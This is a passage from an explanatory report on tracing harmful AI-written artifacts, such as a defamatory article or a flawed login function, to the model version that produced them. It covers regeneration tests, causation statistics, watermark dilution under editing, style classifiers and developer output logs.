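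LLMmap is designed to recognise a model despite small differences. But an investigator who plans to re-run an old version needs to notice any difference between the model a company serves today and the one it served under the same name when the artifact appeared.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly with a method that needs next-token probabilities, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that needs only the text a model writes.

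At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always begins its reply to a given input with the same token. But for a few inputs, two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, and the reply can begin with either. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. B3IT finds these border inputs by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then resends them every day.

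Suppose five border inputs each produce two answers equally often. If the model has not changed, three repetitions of one input will all give the same answer a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five inputs on the same day is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so a change to the model would be a much better explanation.

In a live test, B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's records confirmed one of these changes, showing that on 29 January 2026 it began sending requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Anyone who re-ran Mistral 7B there in February to investigate an article from December would have tested Ministral, which could not have written the article.

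Like the hourly tracking, B3IT can't show what changed. It also needs a record from before the change, so the accountant can't start using it after discovering the article. But hourly monitoring would cost only about $0.52 a year for a typical endpoint in the test, and a university or newspaper could easily keep such a record for others to consult.

### Why fingerprinting doesn't work on an artifact

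All of these methods send new questions to a running service. The shop owner has only a function, so these methods can't identify what created it. The accountant has much the same problem. If the website had a chatbot, fingerprinting it would identify the model that answers visitors now, but the site's owner may have used something else to write the article.

An investigator who doesn't know the original prompt could still use part of AdaptPrint, by giving each candidate the first half of the article and comparing its continuation with the real second half. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose questions with fairly predictable answers, because the same model can respond very differently to a request such as one for a romantic poem. Its responses would probably also vary widely for a news article with invented accusations.

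Even with the exact prompt, similar versions are hard to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues gave all the candidate models the same prompts. For each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of the models' answers and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding. This removes most of the prompt's effect and makes the differences between the models clearer. The method identified the right one of two Llama models between 63% and 76% of the time, only slightly better than the 61% to 72% without this step.

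### Running a regeneration test

A regeneration test doesn't try to reproduce the artifact word for word. If a function has 200 tokens and a version gives each of them an average probability of 80%, the chance of writing exactly that function is about 0.8²⁰⁰, or 4 in 100 billion billion. The test instead measures how often each version produces the feature that did the harm. For the login flaw, an investigator would:

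1. List the model versions that were available when the contributor made the commit, and in the weeks before, since code may wait some time before a contributor commits it.
2. Copy the library as it stood just before the commit.
3. Write several requests that the contributor might plausibly have made. The pull request or an earlier bug report may describe the task.
4. Decide what counts as the flaw before seeing any results. Here, a short program can create an account without a password and try to log in with an empty one.
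5. Give each request to each version many times, and count how many of the resulting functions let the program in.

Large tests across many model versions are practical. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite up to 4,000 scientific abstracts each, producing almost 92,000 usable texts. They requested OpenAI's models by version-specific names and excluded names that the company reassigns from one version to another.

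The accountant could arrange a similar test using an invented person's name, to avoid producing hundreds of new libels. The test could measure how many versions agree to write an article accusing someone of theft, and how often they add false quotations without being asked. If one version often added them, the website's owner might not have invented the quotations. But the accountant has nothing like the library's code or the pull request to suggest what the owner typed.

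### Scoring the artifact with public weights

If a candidate's weights are public, an investigator can calculate the probability of the artifact directly. The model reads the assumed request and the artifact, and software records the probability of each token given everything before it. The logarithm of the artifact's probability is the sum of the tokens' logarithms:

log P(artifact | request) = Σ_t log P(token_t | request, earlier tokens)

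Open weights make imitations like those in ATLAS unnecessary. Li and colleagues tried a similar calculation with four small open models, two Llama and two Qwen. They collected 50 answers from each model and scored them with all four. Each model generally gave the highest probability to its own answers.

Small differences per token add up quickly. If the average log probability per token is −0.30 for one version and −0.35 for another, a 200-token function is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under the first version. That ratio holds only for the request that the investigator assumed. If the request mentioned another part of the library, the function might be more probable under the second version. An investigator should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible requests and distrust any result that depends heavily on the wording.

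### From flaw rates to the probability of causation

Scoring helps to establish which version produced the function. Counting flaws can also show whether the choice of version made a difference.

Suppose the suspected version writes the login flaw in 12% of samples and its predecessor writes it in 3%. The relative risk, RR, is the first rate divided by the second, which is 4. The excess fraction is the share of the suspected version's flaws that go beyond what the predecessor's rate would produce:

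(RR − 1) / RR = (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

In 100 functions from each version, the suspected version would produce about 12 flaws and its predecessor about 3, so 9 of the 12 are excess, a fraction of 0.75. If the predecessor's rate were 9%, only 3 of the 12 would be excess, a fraction of 0.25. The excess fraction is more than one half when the relative risk (the suspected version's flaw rate divided by its predecessor's) is more than 2.

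The shop owner wants to know how likely it is that the predecessor would have avoided the flaw, given that the suspected version wrote it. This is the probability of causation. The rates at which the two versions produce the flaw don't fully determine it, because nobody can observe what both versions would have done on the same occasion.

Imagine 100 occasions on which a programmer asks for the login function. The suspected version would write the flaw on 12 of them and the predecessor on 3. The probability of causation depends on how far these occasions overlap:

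| Overlap | Flaws the predecessor would also have written | Flaws it would have avoided | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 9 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| None | 0 | 12 | 12/12 = 1 |

The overlap is at most 3, so the probability of causation is at least 0.75. The excess fraction is therefore a lower bound. It is exact if the predecessor would never have written the flaw on an occasion when the suspected version would have avoided it. That could be roughly true if an update simply made a model less careful about missing passwords. It is less plausible if the two versions write login functions quite differently, because each may then make mistakes that the other doesn't.

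Even the lower bound assumes that the suspected version wrote the function and that the test reproduces the original conditions closely enough for the rates to apply. A regeneration test does avoid one problem with counts from real projects, such as the Vibe Security Radar's, because it gives every version the same tasks. In real projects, programmers may give their hardest tasks to the newest model, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

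Random outputs make the probability of causation harder to interpret. For one fixed request, the predecessor would avoid the flaw on 97% of its attempts. If its random draws are independent of the suspected version's, the probability of causation is 0.97, well above the lower bound. But a second attempt by the suspected version would also have avoided the flaw 88% of the time, so most of the 97% reflects chance on one attempt rather than a difference between the versions.

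The excess fraction is zero when two versions have the same flaw rate, so it leaves out this kind of luck. That makes it the better guide to whether to blame the version, even if it is a cautious estimate of what the predecessor would have done that day.

The choice of comparison also matters. A version could do much worse than its predecessor but no worse than other models on sale at the time, or than a typical programmer. The shop owner might reasonably blame the developer for the decline from the predecessor, while the library's maintainer might conclude from the other comparisons that switching models would not have helped.

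### Sampling error and the wrong prompt

A rate from a limited number of samples is only an estimate. Suppose an investigator takes n samples from each version and finds a flaws from the suspected version and b from its predecessor. The standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is approximately:

√(1/a + 1/b − 2/n)

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for the logarithm, which the investigator can convert into an interval for the excess fraction:

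| Samples from each version | Flaw rates of 12% and 3% | Flaw rates of 12% and 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 to 0.93 | Below 0 to 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 to 0.83 | 0.03 to 0.42 |

With 100 samples, even a fourfold difference, such as 12 flaws against the predecessor's 3, is very uncertain because the predecessor's count is so small. Even if the predecessor produced no flaws in 100 samples, its true rate could be as high as about 3%. A thousand samples are enough to show that the fourfold difference is large, but barely enough to show that a version with a 12% flaw rate is worse than one with a 9% rate.

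More samples can't correct for the wrong prompt. The rates in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer could depend on what the contributor asked for:

| Request | Suspected version | Predecessor | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login function | 12% | 3% | 0.75 |
| The same, in a project whose older code treats a missing password as an empty one | 60% | 54% | 0.10 |
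| The same, with a reminder that some accounts have no password | 1% | 1% | 0 |

In the second case, both versions mostly copy a mistake that was already in the project, so the choice of version hardly matters. The confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about which request is closest to the original. An investigator who can't tell should report the result for each request, because an average of the three would depend on how many requests of each type the investigator happened to write.

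### Recreating the original conditions

The system prompt can change the result as much as the user's request. If the contributor used Claude Code during the few days in April 2026 when it had a faulty system prompt, running the same model through the API would test the model without that prompt. Some developers publish their system prompts or the code of their tools, and an investigator may be able to install the version of the tool from that time. Otherwise, the investigator has to guess the system prompt or accept that the test is incomplete.

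A coding agent reads other files, searches the web, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes, so its first draft of the login function may be very different from the one it commits. The investigator therefore needs to run the whole agent on the old copy of the library and test the code it finally produces. Some of the original conditions may be impossible to recover, such as a web page that has changed since the agent read it.

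Settings unrelated to login functions can also distort the count. Żatuchin found that 136 stored answers from GPT-5.2 were empty in tests that limited answers to 1,024 tokens. These were concentrated on prompts that call for long answers. An investigator who counted an empty answer as a function without the flaw would underestimate that version's flaw rate, and might do so more for one version than another.

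The service might also be running the wrong model. Some companies resell access to well-known models, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines whether these "shadow APIs" provide the models they claim to. The risk is greatest when a reseller still offers a version that the developer has withdrawn, since the investigator can no longer compare the reseller's model with the original. The investigator could still detect a substitution using answers to LLMmap's questions, or a set of border inputs, saved while the developer offered the version.

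### Retired versions

A regeneration test requires access to the candidate versions, and developers regularly withdraw them. On 13 September 2026, Nakajima and Mizuno could still use 14 dated or otherwise specific versions of OpenAI's main models, from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to the three GPT-5.6 models. At least five of them will be unavailable by April 2027.

The table gives some recent and upcoming retirements from the schedules that OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* publish:

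| Version | Date in its full name | Notice of retirement | End of API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

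Most of these versions are available for less than a year and a half. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced the login flaw and an intruder first exploited it in December 2026, the shop owner would be too late to test that version through Anthropic's API. Anthropic announced on 23 November that it would also retire Claude Opus 4.5, so anyone who suspects that version would need to collect samples soon.

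Before shutting down a model, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods, and the company gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but an individual with one faulty function probably could not afford this.

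Google permanently deactivates retired versions on its cloud platform, and a request for one typically returns an error, which makes the problem obvious. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements, reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced automatic routing for Gemini 2.5 and Argon models as part of their retirement. This appears to mean that a different model may answer a request for one of these. A regeneration test could then run without errors but measure the wrong version, so the investigator needs to check the announcements as well as the model name in the request.

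A developer can withdraw a model from sale and still keep its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It said it still had to end public access because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, but it was exploring ways to keep some available after retirement. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no similar promise about weights. For now, a third party who needs a retired Claude model would generally have to persuade Anthropic to run the test or provide access.

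Open-weight models are much easier to test years later. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it after its developer stops supporting it, and the site that hosts the files usually gives each revision its own identifying code. Nakajima and Mizuno recorded these codes for all nine open-weight versions they used. If the contributor to the login library had used one of those models, an investigator in 2030 could still load the same weights and count the flaws.

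## Why edited and mixed outputs defeat attribution

Watermark detectors and style classifiers work best on text that comes straight from a model. By the time an artifact harms someone, other people or models have often changed it. The website's owner may have rewritten parts of the article about the accountant, or asked a second chatbot to make it sound more like a newspaper. Several contributors may have worked on the login function since a model wrote it. Each artifact would then be a mixed output, meaning that more than one person or model contributed to it.

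Mixing removes evidence of which version wrote a text, because it replaces some of the words that the model generated. It can also mean that no single version wrote the text. If one version made up the false quotations in an article and another reworded the whole article, the first wrote the false content and the second wrote the final wording.

### Content and wording can have different authors

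*D2C-Routing* (2026), a study of how to detect mixed text, separates the origin of a document's content from the origin of its wording. Either can come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. A single score for how AI-like a text seems can't show whether a person wrote the story and a model worded it, or the reverse.

Rewording the lies about the accountant can remove a watermark but leave the lies intact, because the watermark is in the wording. If the website's owner read a model's false accusations and retold them from memory, a test would find no watermark, even though a model had invented every lie.

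Desai and colleagues tested whether models can judge ideas and prose separately. Claude Fable 5.2, which did best overall, recognised AI prose in 96.5% of texts that a model had written from its own ideas, but in only 81.2% of texts in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas. The gap depends partly on how AI prose is defined. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only if the editing passes a threshold. Detectors that use different definitions can therefore disagree about the same polished article.

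Fable 5.2 was better at judging ideas. It correctly classified 99.3% of the texts with human ideas in AI prose and 98.0% of those with AI ideas in human prose, though Gemini 4 Argon correctly classified only 30% of the second kind. But the test only determines whether a person or a model had the ideas, so it can't identify the model version. An article may also combine a person's accusations with a model's quotations, and a single verdict on its ideas would then be partly wrong.

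The table lists the main kinds of mixing, the evidence that tends to survive each, and what "the version that wrote it" can still mean.

| What happened | Evidence that tends to survive | What "the version that wrote it" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| A person edited a model's text | The watermark and style of untouched passages | The version that drafted those passages |
| A model polished a person's text | Faint traces in the sentences it changed | The version that chose some of the wording |
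| Several models wrote parts in turn | Each model's traces in its own part | A different version for each part |
| One model rewrote another's text | The second model's watermark, and some of both styles | The version that supplied the content, or the one that chose the words |
| People reformatted, refactored or merged code | The code's behaviour, and older commits if they still exist | The version that first introduced the flaw |

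Philosophers have long discussed whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) applies this puzzle to paraphrased text and concludes that authorship depends on the purpose of the attribution. If the content matters, the original writer should remain the author. If the purpose is to detect which model's style the text follows, the paraphrasing model is more naturally considered the author.

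For a third party, the useful question is which model version supplied the harmful part of the text. That part is usually the content, but a small change in wording can also do harm. Suppose a website's owner wrote that some clients suspected an accountant of stealing, and a model asked to tighten the prose changed this to "the accountant stole from clients". The model would have written the most damaging claim in the article while changing only a few words and leaving almost no trace.

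The accountant's lawyer may go to the wrong company if a second model rewrote the article. If ChatGPT wrote the article and Claude rewrote it, Anthropic's detector could correctly find Claude's watermark, because Claude chose the final words. The lawyer would still need to ask the website's owner where the draft came from. When two models write separate paragraphs, both companies' detectors may correctly give a positive result.

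### How replacing words dilutes a watermark

Consider again the 200-token text with 90 green tokens. Chance would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so the z-score is about 6.5. Suppose the website's owner replaces half of the tokens, chosen at random. About 45 green tokens survive. The owner doesn't have the key, so about a quarter of the 100 new tokens are green by chance, which adds 25. The expected count is 70, and:

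z = (70 − 50) / 6.1 ≈ 3.3

If the owner replaces three quarters of the tokens, the 50 survivors include about 22.5 green ones and the 150 new tokens include about 37.5. The expected green count is 60, which gives a z-score of about 1.6. If the text stays the same length, the expected z-score is the original score times the share of tokens that survive.

As a text is edited, the version becomes harder to identify before the developer does. The table gives the approximate chance of passing the thresholds given earlier (2.33 for a single key and 3.5 for 40 version keys) if the watermark makes 45% of the original tokens green on average.

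| Tokens replaced | Expected green tokens | Expected z | Chance of detecting the developer's single key | Chance of detecting the version's own key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 6.5 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| A quarter | 80 | 4.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Half | 70 | 3.3 | 80% | 41% |
| Three quarters | 60 | 1.6 | 24% | 4% |

Editing also makes a version number encoded in the watermark harder to read correctly. Replacing half of the tokens would reduce the chance of reading the earlier six-bit number correctly from 79% to below 30%.

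These figures assume that every surviving token keeps its value as evidence. That is true if the green list stays the same throughout the text, but in most designs each token's list depends on the tokens just before it. If someone replaces one of those, the detector will rebuild the wrong list for the next token, which will then be green only by chance. A single replacement can therefore make several nearby tokens useless as evidence.

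Suppose a share s of the tokens survives, the replacements are scattered at random, and each list depends on the previous h tokens. A token is still useful only if it and all h tokens before it survive, which has a probability of:

s^(h+1)

For the 200-token text, the expected z-scores are:

| Tokens replaced | Fixed list | List depends on the last token | List depends on the last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
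| 10% | 5.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The pattern of editing matters as much as the amount. If the website's owner replaced only the second half of the article, nearly all of the surviving tokens would remain useful for detection, even in a design that looks back four tokens. Deleting the second half would weaken the signal even less, because no unmarked text would take its place, and the expected score would be 4.6. A light edit that changes one word in every four could hide the watermark better than cutting half the article.

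SynthID-Text's tournament also depends on the last few tokens, so scattered edits should harm both it and the version Claude uses in a similar way. OpenAI's detection rate was 17% after a quarter of the words had changed, which fits this pattern. If each changed word had destroyed only its own evidence, the rate would probably still have been about half.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, compared the designs by hiding watermarked passages from two small open models in longer human documents and searching for them. When the watermark's lists depended on preceding tokens, the search found at least 91% of the unedited passages in every setting. After the researchers randomly swapped a fifth of the words, it found 18% to 38%, depending on the threshold. With a fixed list, it found 74% to 100% after the same swapping. Swapping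 changes only the order of the words, so it is an especially easy test for a fixed list.

Rewriting the passages with GPT-3.5 did much more damage. The search then found 5% to 17% of passages with context-dependent lists, and 4% to 51% of those with a fixed list. A fixed list also favours the same words everywhere, so an outsider with enough samples can work out which words those are, a disadvantage these tests don't measure.

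### Searching for a passage that survived

If the surviving words are all in one place, testing that place alone gives a better result than testing the whole text. Suppose the website's owner replaced 150 of the 200 tokens but left one paragraph of 50 untouched. Chance would give 12.5 green tokens in that paragraph, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The expected number is 22.5, so:

z = (22.5 − 12.5) / 3.1 ≈ 3.3

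This is twice the score for the whole text. By the usual approximation, unmarked text would score that high by chance about once in 2,000 times.

But that probability applies only if the investigator chose the paragraph for some independent reason, such as that it contains the false quotations. An investigator who doesn't know where to look could try every block of 50 tokens, and a 200-token text has 151 of them. If each test has a false-positive rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 151/2,000, or about 8%. The true figure is lower because the blocks overlap, so their results tend to be correlated.

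To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1% for the whole text, the investigator would have to raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.8. The untouched paragraph would usually fall short, because a surviving passage would need about 70 tokens, rather than 50, for its average score to reach the threshold. An article of 2,000 tokens has 1,951 possible 50-token blocks, so the threshold rises to about 4.4 and the passage would need about 90 tokens. Trying blocks of different lengths raises the threshold further.

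Zhao and colleagues reduce the number of tests by dividing the text into blocks of 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, and so on. Any watermarked passage long enough for the smallest blocks contains at least one block that is at least a quarter as long as the passage. The search is faster, but the block may cover only part of the surviving passage, which weakens the signal.

In one experiment, a watermarked passage made up about a tenth of each document. When the lists depended on preceding tokens, the search found 93% of these passages, while a test of the whole document found 69% at the same overall false-positive rate. With a fixed list, the search found 87% and the whole-document test found less than 1%. The search's false-positive rate for each block was only 1 in 10,000 in both cases, but when the lists depended on preceding tokens, it reported a watermark in 8.2% of documents without one.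 A newspaper that checked 1,000 human-written articles this way could expect about 82 false alarms.

*WaterSeeker* (2024), a similar search method, uses a much stricter false-positive rate of one in a million for each block. Its blocks overlap, which prevents a reliable calculation of the rate for a whole document, so the paper relies on large simulations. The accountant's lawyer should therefore ask for the detector's false-positive rate on entire articles, with the search step included, as well as the score of the best paragraph.

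### What paraphrasing does to style

Style can survive a rewrite better than a watermark does, because style includes the order of ideas and the choice of details as well as the words. Modarres and colleagues had a language model paraphrase first about a third of the sentences in answers from their eight model families, and then all of them. They removed layout, punctuation and similar clues from the paraphrased answers, as they had from the unedited ones.

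| Features | Original answer | A third of sentences paraphrased | Whole answer paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and structure | 52% | 51% | 48% | 23% |
| Vocabulary and grammar | 61% | 58% | 53% | 42% |
| Exact wording | 80% | 74% | 68% | 54% |
| Meaning | 66% | 64% | 58% | 42% |
| All of these together | 81% | 78% | 72% | 56% |

Paraphrasing lowered attribution accuracy by about ten percentage points, a much smaller drop than it caused for the watermarks in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Removing the layout and punctuation as well lowered accuracy by another 16 points. Someone who pastes a paraphrased answer into a website may remove some of this formatting unintentionally.

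The classifier's 56% accuracy is far above the 12.5% expected by chance, but it still named the wrong family nearly half the time. Naming the right version would be harder, because closely related models were already difficult to separate before paraphrasing.

If Claude paraphrased an article by ChatGPT, a style classifier might still attribute the text to ChatGPT while Anthropic's detector found Claude's watermark. Both results could be right. When tests disagree, then, the text may be mixed, or one of the tests may have failed.

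Another way to make a classifier more robust is to analyze the argument instead of the words. *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are* (Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues, 2026) uses software to extract a text's claims and the links between them as a graph. A neural network then learns which patterns are typical of each model. For example, one model might answer each objection immediately and another might save the answers for the end, a difference that would remain if someone reworded the sentences.

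They compared this method with Longformer, a neural network that classifies the text itself. The graph method was up to 27 percentage points more accurate on texts that had been paraphrased or back-translated (translated into another language and back again). It was 19 points more accurate on texts from model versions that neither method had trained on. These figures are differences between the two methods, not accuracy rates. A 27-point gain could be a rise from 30% to 57% or from 65% to 92%, and only the second would give the accountant much confidence.

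The argument's structure may also have come from a person. If the website's owner gave the model an outline or a draft to polish, the graph would reflect the owner's reasoning more than the model's. The method has nothing to analyse in the login function, though it might work on a pull request that explains the change at length.

Researchers can also train classifiers to tolerate small edits. *T5-CSBoost* (Kulatilleke, Baktashmotlagh et al., 2026) found that light paraphrasing and small changes to words or characters significantly reduce the accuracy of many detectors. Its method trains a classifier on sets of three texts, two from one source and one from another, to place the two from the same source closer together. This encourages the classifier to rely on habits that all of a model's texts share instead of a few distinctive words. The paper reports that the method resists even very heavy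 changes of this kind. But a classifier can use only the evidence that remains in the text, and a short article that someone has thoroughly rewritten may contain very little.

Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing also only partly hides the identity of human authors. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the users behind 16.8% of Reddit comments, and still identified 10.4% after Gemini 4 Argon had rewritten the comments to disguise their style. People return to the same subjects and opinions, and these survive a rewrite. A model that writes whatever its users request probably leaves fewer such clues, so it may not remain as recognisable after paraphrasing.

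Someone can make any of these changes deliberately to conceal a text's origin, and the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do it. Attribution will therefore tend to work better on careless users than on determined ones. If the accountant finds no watermark and no recognisable style, that is weak evidence that a person wrote the article. A deliberate editor could also introduce another model's habits, so a positive result based on style alone calls for caution.

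### Attributing each part separately

The accountant needs to know who wrote the accusation and the quotations, but not who wrote the paragraph about the firm's history. Segment-level attribution is meant to provide this information by identifying the author of each part of a text.

Some methods look for the points where authorship changes. *DAMASHA* (2025) does this by combining stylistic features with a measure of how predictable each word is, and tests the method on text in which someone has tried to disguise the AI-written parts. The method performed better than earlier ones, but problems remain. Methods that assign each sentence a single author also cannot correctly label a sentence that a person starts and a model finishes.

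Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, work with individual tokens instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Software scores each token by how typical it is of a language model's writing.
2. It averages each score with those of nearby tokens, giving closer ones more weight.
3. It chooses how many neighbours to include for each token, using the widest window whose average is still consistent with those of narrower windows.
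4. It divides the averaged scores into two groups, one for the person and one for the model.

The averaging is essential because a single word gives very little evidence of who wrote it. In one test on stories, averaging raised the AUC from about 0.60 for individual tokens to 0.85. But averaging also blurs the boundaries between authors. The AUC was 0.72 when a person and a model took turns within every two sentences, and 0.95 when they took turns within every 16.

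The method performed worse on real collaboration than on artificial mixtures. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.89 on texts the researchers made by having current models continue human writing. It fell to 0.765 on 1,445 stories and essays by 63 volunteers, who could accept, reject or revise suggestions from GPT-3, an older model. That was still the best result of the seven methods the researchers tested, and one trained detector scored 0.491, slightly worse than chance.

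With an AUC of 0.765, the scores could help identify which paragraphs of the article to check more closely, but they couldn't reliably show that a model wrote a particular quotation. The method also only distinguishes human writing from model writing. To find the version, the accountant would have to run another test on the AI-written parts, which are shorter than the article and so contain less evidence. If the first test put the boundary in the wrong place, the text in the second test would include some of the owner's own words.

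A watermark's key can identify the developer, and the location of the green tokens can show which part of a text that developer's model wrote. Zhao and colleagues tested a method for locating watermarked passages on news-like text from a small model. When the green lists depended on preceding tokens, the passages the method marked had an average overlap score of 0.66 with the true passages. The score is the length the two share divided by the total length they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. In their tests of editing, the score dropped to 0.03 after GPT-3.5 rewrote the passages. Locating a watermark therefore helps mainly when someone has inserted a model's paragraph into an article without changing it.

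### How often people revise agents' code

Code also changes between a model's first attempt and the version that reaches users. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that Claude Code helped create in 157 open-source projects. All dated from the tool's first ten weeks, in early 2025. Maintainers accepted 475, and 214 of those (45.1%) changed between submission and acceptance.

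In a typical revised pull request, the later commits changed almost as many lines as the first one had. Of the revised pull requests, 47.7% included bug fixes, 27.1% refactoring and 23.4% style changes. One revision made the program stop with an error when it failed to handle a file, instead of giving a warning and continuing with damaged data. The login flaw is the same kind of problem as the one this revision fixed, because the function continues when it should refuse.

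In 88 of the 214 revised pull requests, at least one of the later commits also named Claude as a co-author, so 45.1% is not the share that people rewrote. A reviewer may have pointed out a problem and the contributor may have asked Claude to fix it. Horikawa and colleagues describe other research in which people more often guided agents or enforced a project's conventions than edited the code directly. A model might then have written all of the final lines, while a person's instruction determined what they do.

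The figure also misses some changes. Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as unrevised if it contained only one commit, but a contributor could have edited Claude's code before making that commit. Other people could also have changed the code after the project accepted it. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which people made most of the later changes to files that agents had written.

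People revise each other's code nearly as often. Among comparable pull requests made without an agent, 41.5% of those accepted were changed first, which was not a statistically significant difference from the share for agent-made ones. Coding agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so the share of their pull requests that people revise could be quite different today. But as long as projects review code, a commit trailer that names Claude will often cover work by several people and more than one model version.

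### What survives in revised code

Reformatting a program leaves its syntax tree intact, but refactoring reorganises the code without changing what it does. A contributor might split the login function in two, rename its variables and move half of it to another file, which would remove most of the evidence of style.

Careful refactoring preserves the flaw, however. If the function accepted an empty password before, it will still accept one afterwards. The shop owner can repeat the login test on older copies of the library to find the commit that introduced the flaw, even if no line from that commit survives. For refactored code, the most useful meaning of "the version that wrote it" is the version that introduced the harmful behaviour, rather than the one that last arranged the lines.

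The test can lead to a commit with several authors, especially if the project squashes its commits. If a model wrote a password check and a person deleted it before committing, the commit's trailer would correctly name the model as a contributor, but the person would have introduced the flaw.

Recording attribution when code is written can help. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that the makers of coding agents record it at each commit, since later detection can't recover a missing signature. Line-range records such as Agent Trace's are more precise than a commit trailer, but someone has to add new ones as people and models change the code.

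An edit is more likely to break a content hash that covers more lines. Suppose a tool stores one hash for the whole 12-line login function, and a contributor then renames a variable that appears in four lines. The hash no longer matches, although the other eight lines are exactly as the model wrote them. If the tool had stored a hash for each line, those eight would still match.

Hashing single lines produces false matches, because thousands of functions contain a line such as `return false`. Several matching lines in a row are better evidence. A tool could also replace all variable names with a standard one before computing the hashes, so that renaming variables doesn't prevent a match. But two models, or a model and a person, may write the same short function with different variable names, and their hashes would then match.

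None of these records can show who deleted a line. If a person deleted the check for empty passwords, every remaining line could still match its hash and correctly identify the model version that wrote it. The shop owner might then blame the model for a flaw that the person introduced. A hash of the whole function would at least no longer match, which would show that the code had changed since the model wrote it. The shop owner would need a copy of the model's original output to find out what had changed.

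## Asking the developer for its records

The company that ran the model may have a direct record of which version produced an artifact, while every method so far works backwards from the artifact or from a note someone attached to it. When a chatbot answers, the company's computers handle the user's prompt, the model's output, the time and the identifier of the exact version, and a log can store all four together.

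A third party is unlikely to find all four anywhere else. A commit trailer may name the version but leaves out the prompt. The website's owner may still have the chat in their account but not know which version answered. A business that uses an API can keep its own log, but the accountant would need that business's cooperation to see it.

The prompt also helps an investigator decide whether the version caused the harm, because they can run a regeneration test on the real request instead of guessing what the user typed.

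### How a lookup works

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that companies store everything their models write and let outsiders check a text against it. A service based on this idea could work as follows:

1. The accountant's lawyer submits the article, with the earliest and latest dates on which someone could have generated it.
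2. Software looks for stored outputs from that period that contain the same passages word for word.
3. If it finds none, it compares content fingerprints, which can allow for small changes such as different spacing.
4. If that fails too, it searches for outputs with a similar meaning.
5. If the best match is close enough, the service returns the version and the time of that output.

Krishna and colleagues' detector returns only yes or no. It could also return the model version without any new technique, provided the company stored the version's identifier with each output.

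To search by meaning, the software converts the article and every stored output into embeddings and calculates:

score = max_i (y′ · y_i) / (|y′| |y_i|)

Here y′ is the embedding of the article and y_i is the embedding of the i-th stored output. The fraction measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and identical texts score 1. With the embedding software that Krishna and colleagues used, random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09, while different human translations of the same paragraph averaged 0.76. The company chooses a threshold and reports a match when the score is above it. A lower threshold finds more rewritten texts but produces more false matches.

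### Finding text that someone has rewritten

Searching stored outputs can identify a model's text even after editing has removed its watermark. Krishna and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase whole passages and set it to change many of the words and reorder the sentences. They used this paraphraser on 300-token answers from a language model, then searched for the originals among 3,000 of the language model's outputs. The table shows the share of heavily paraphrased answers that each method detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

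| Model that wrote the answers | Watermark | Search by meaning | Search by shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 56% | 88% | 98% |
| OPT-13B | 51% | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 85% | 96% |

The search by shared words used BM25, a standard search-engine method that gives more weight to rare words. It probably did best because paraphrases tend to keep names and unusual terms. The article about the accountant would contain several of these, including the accountant's name and the firm's.

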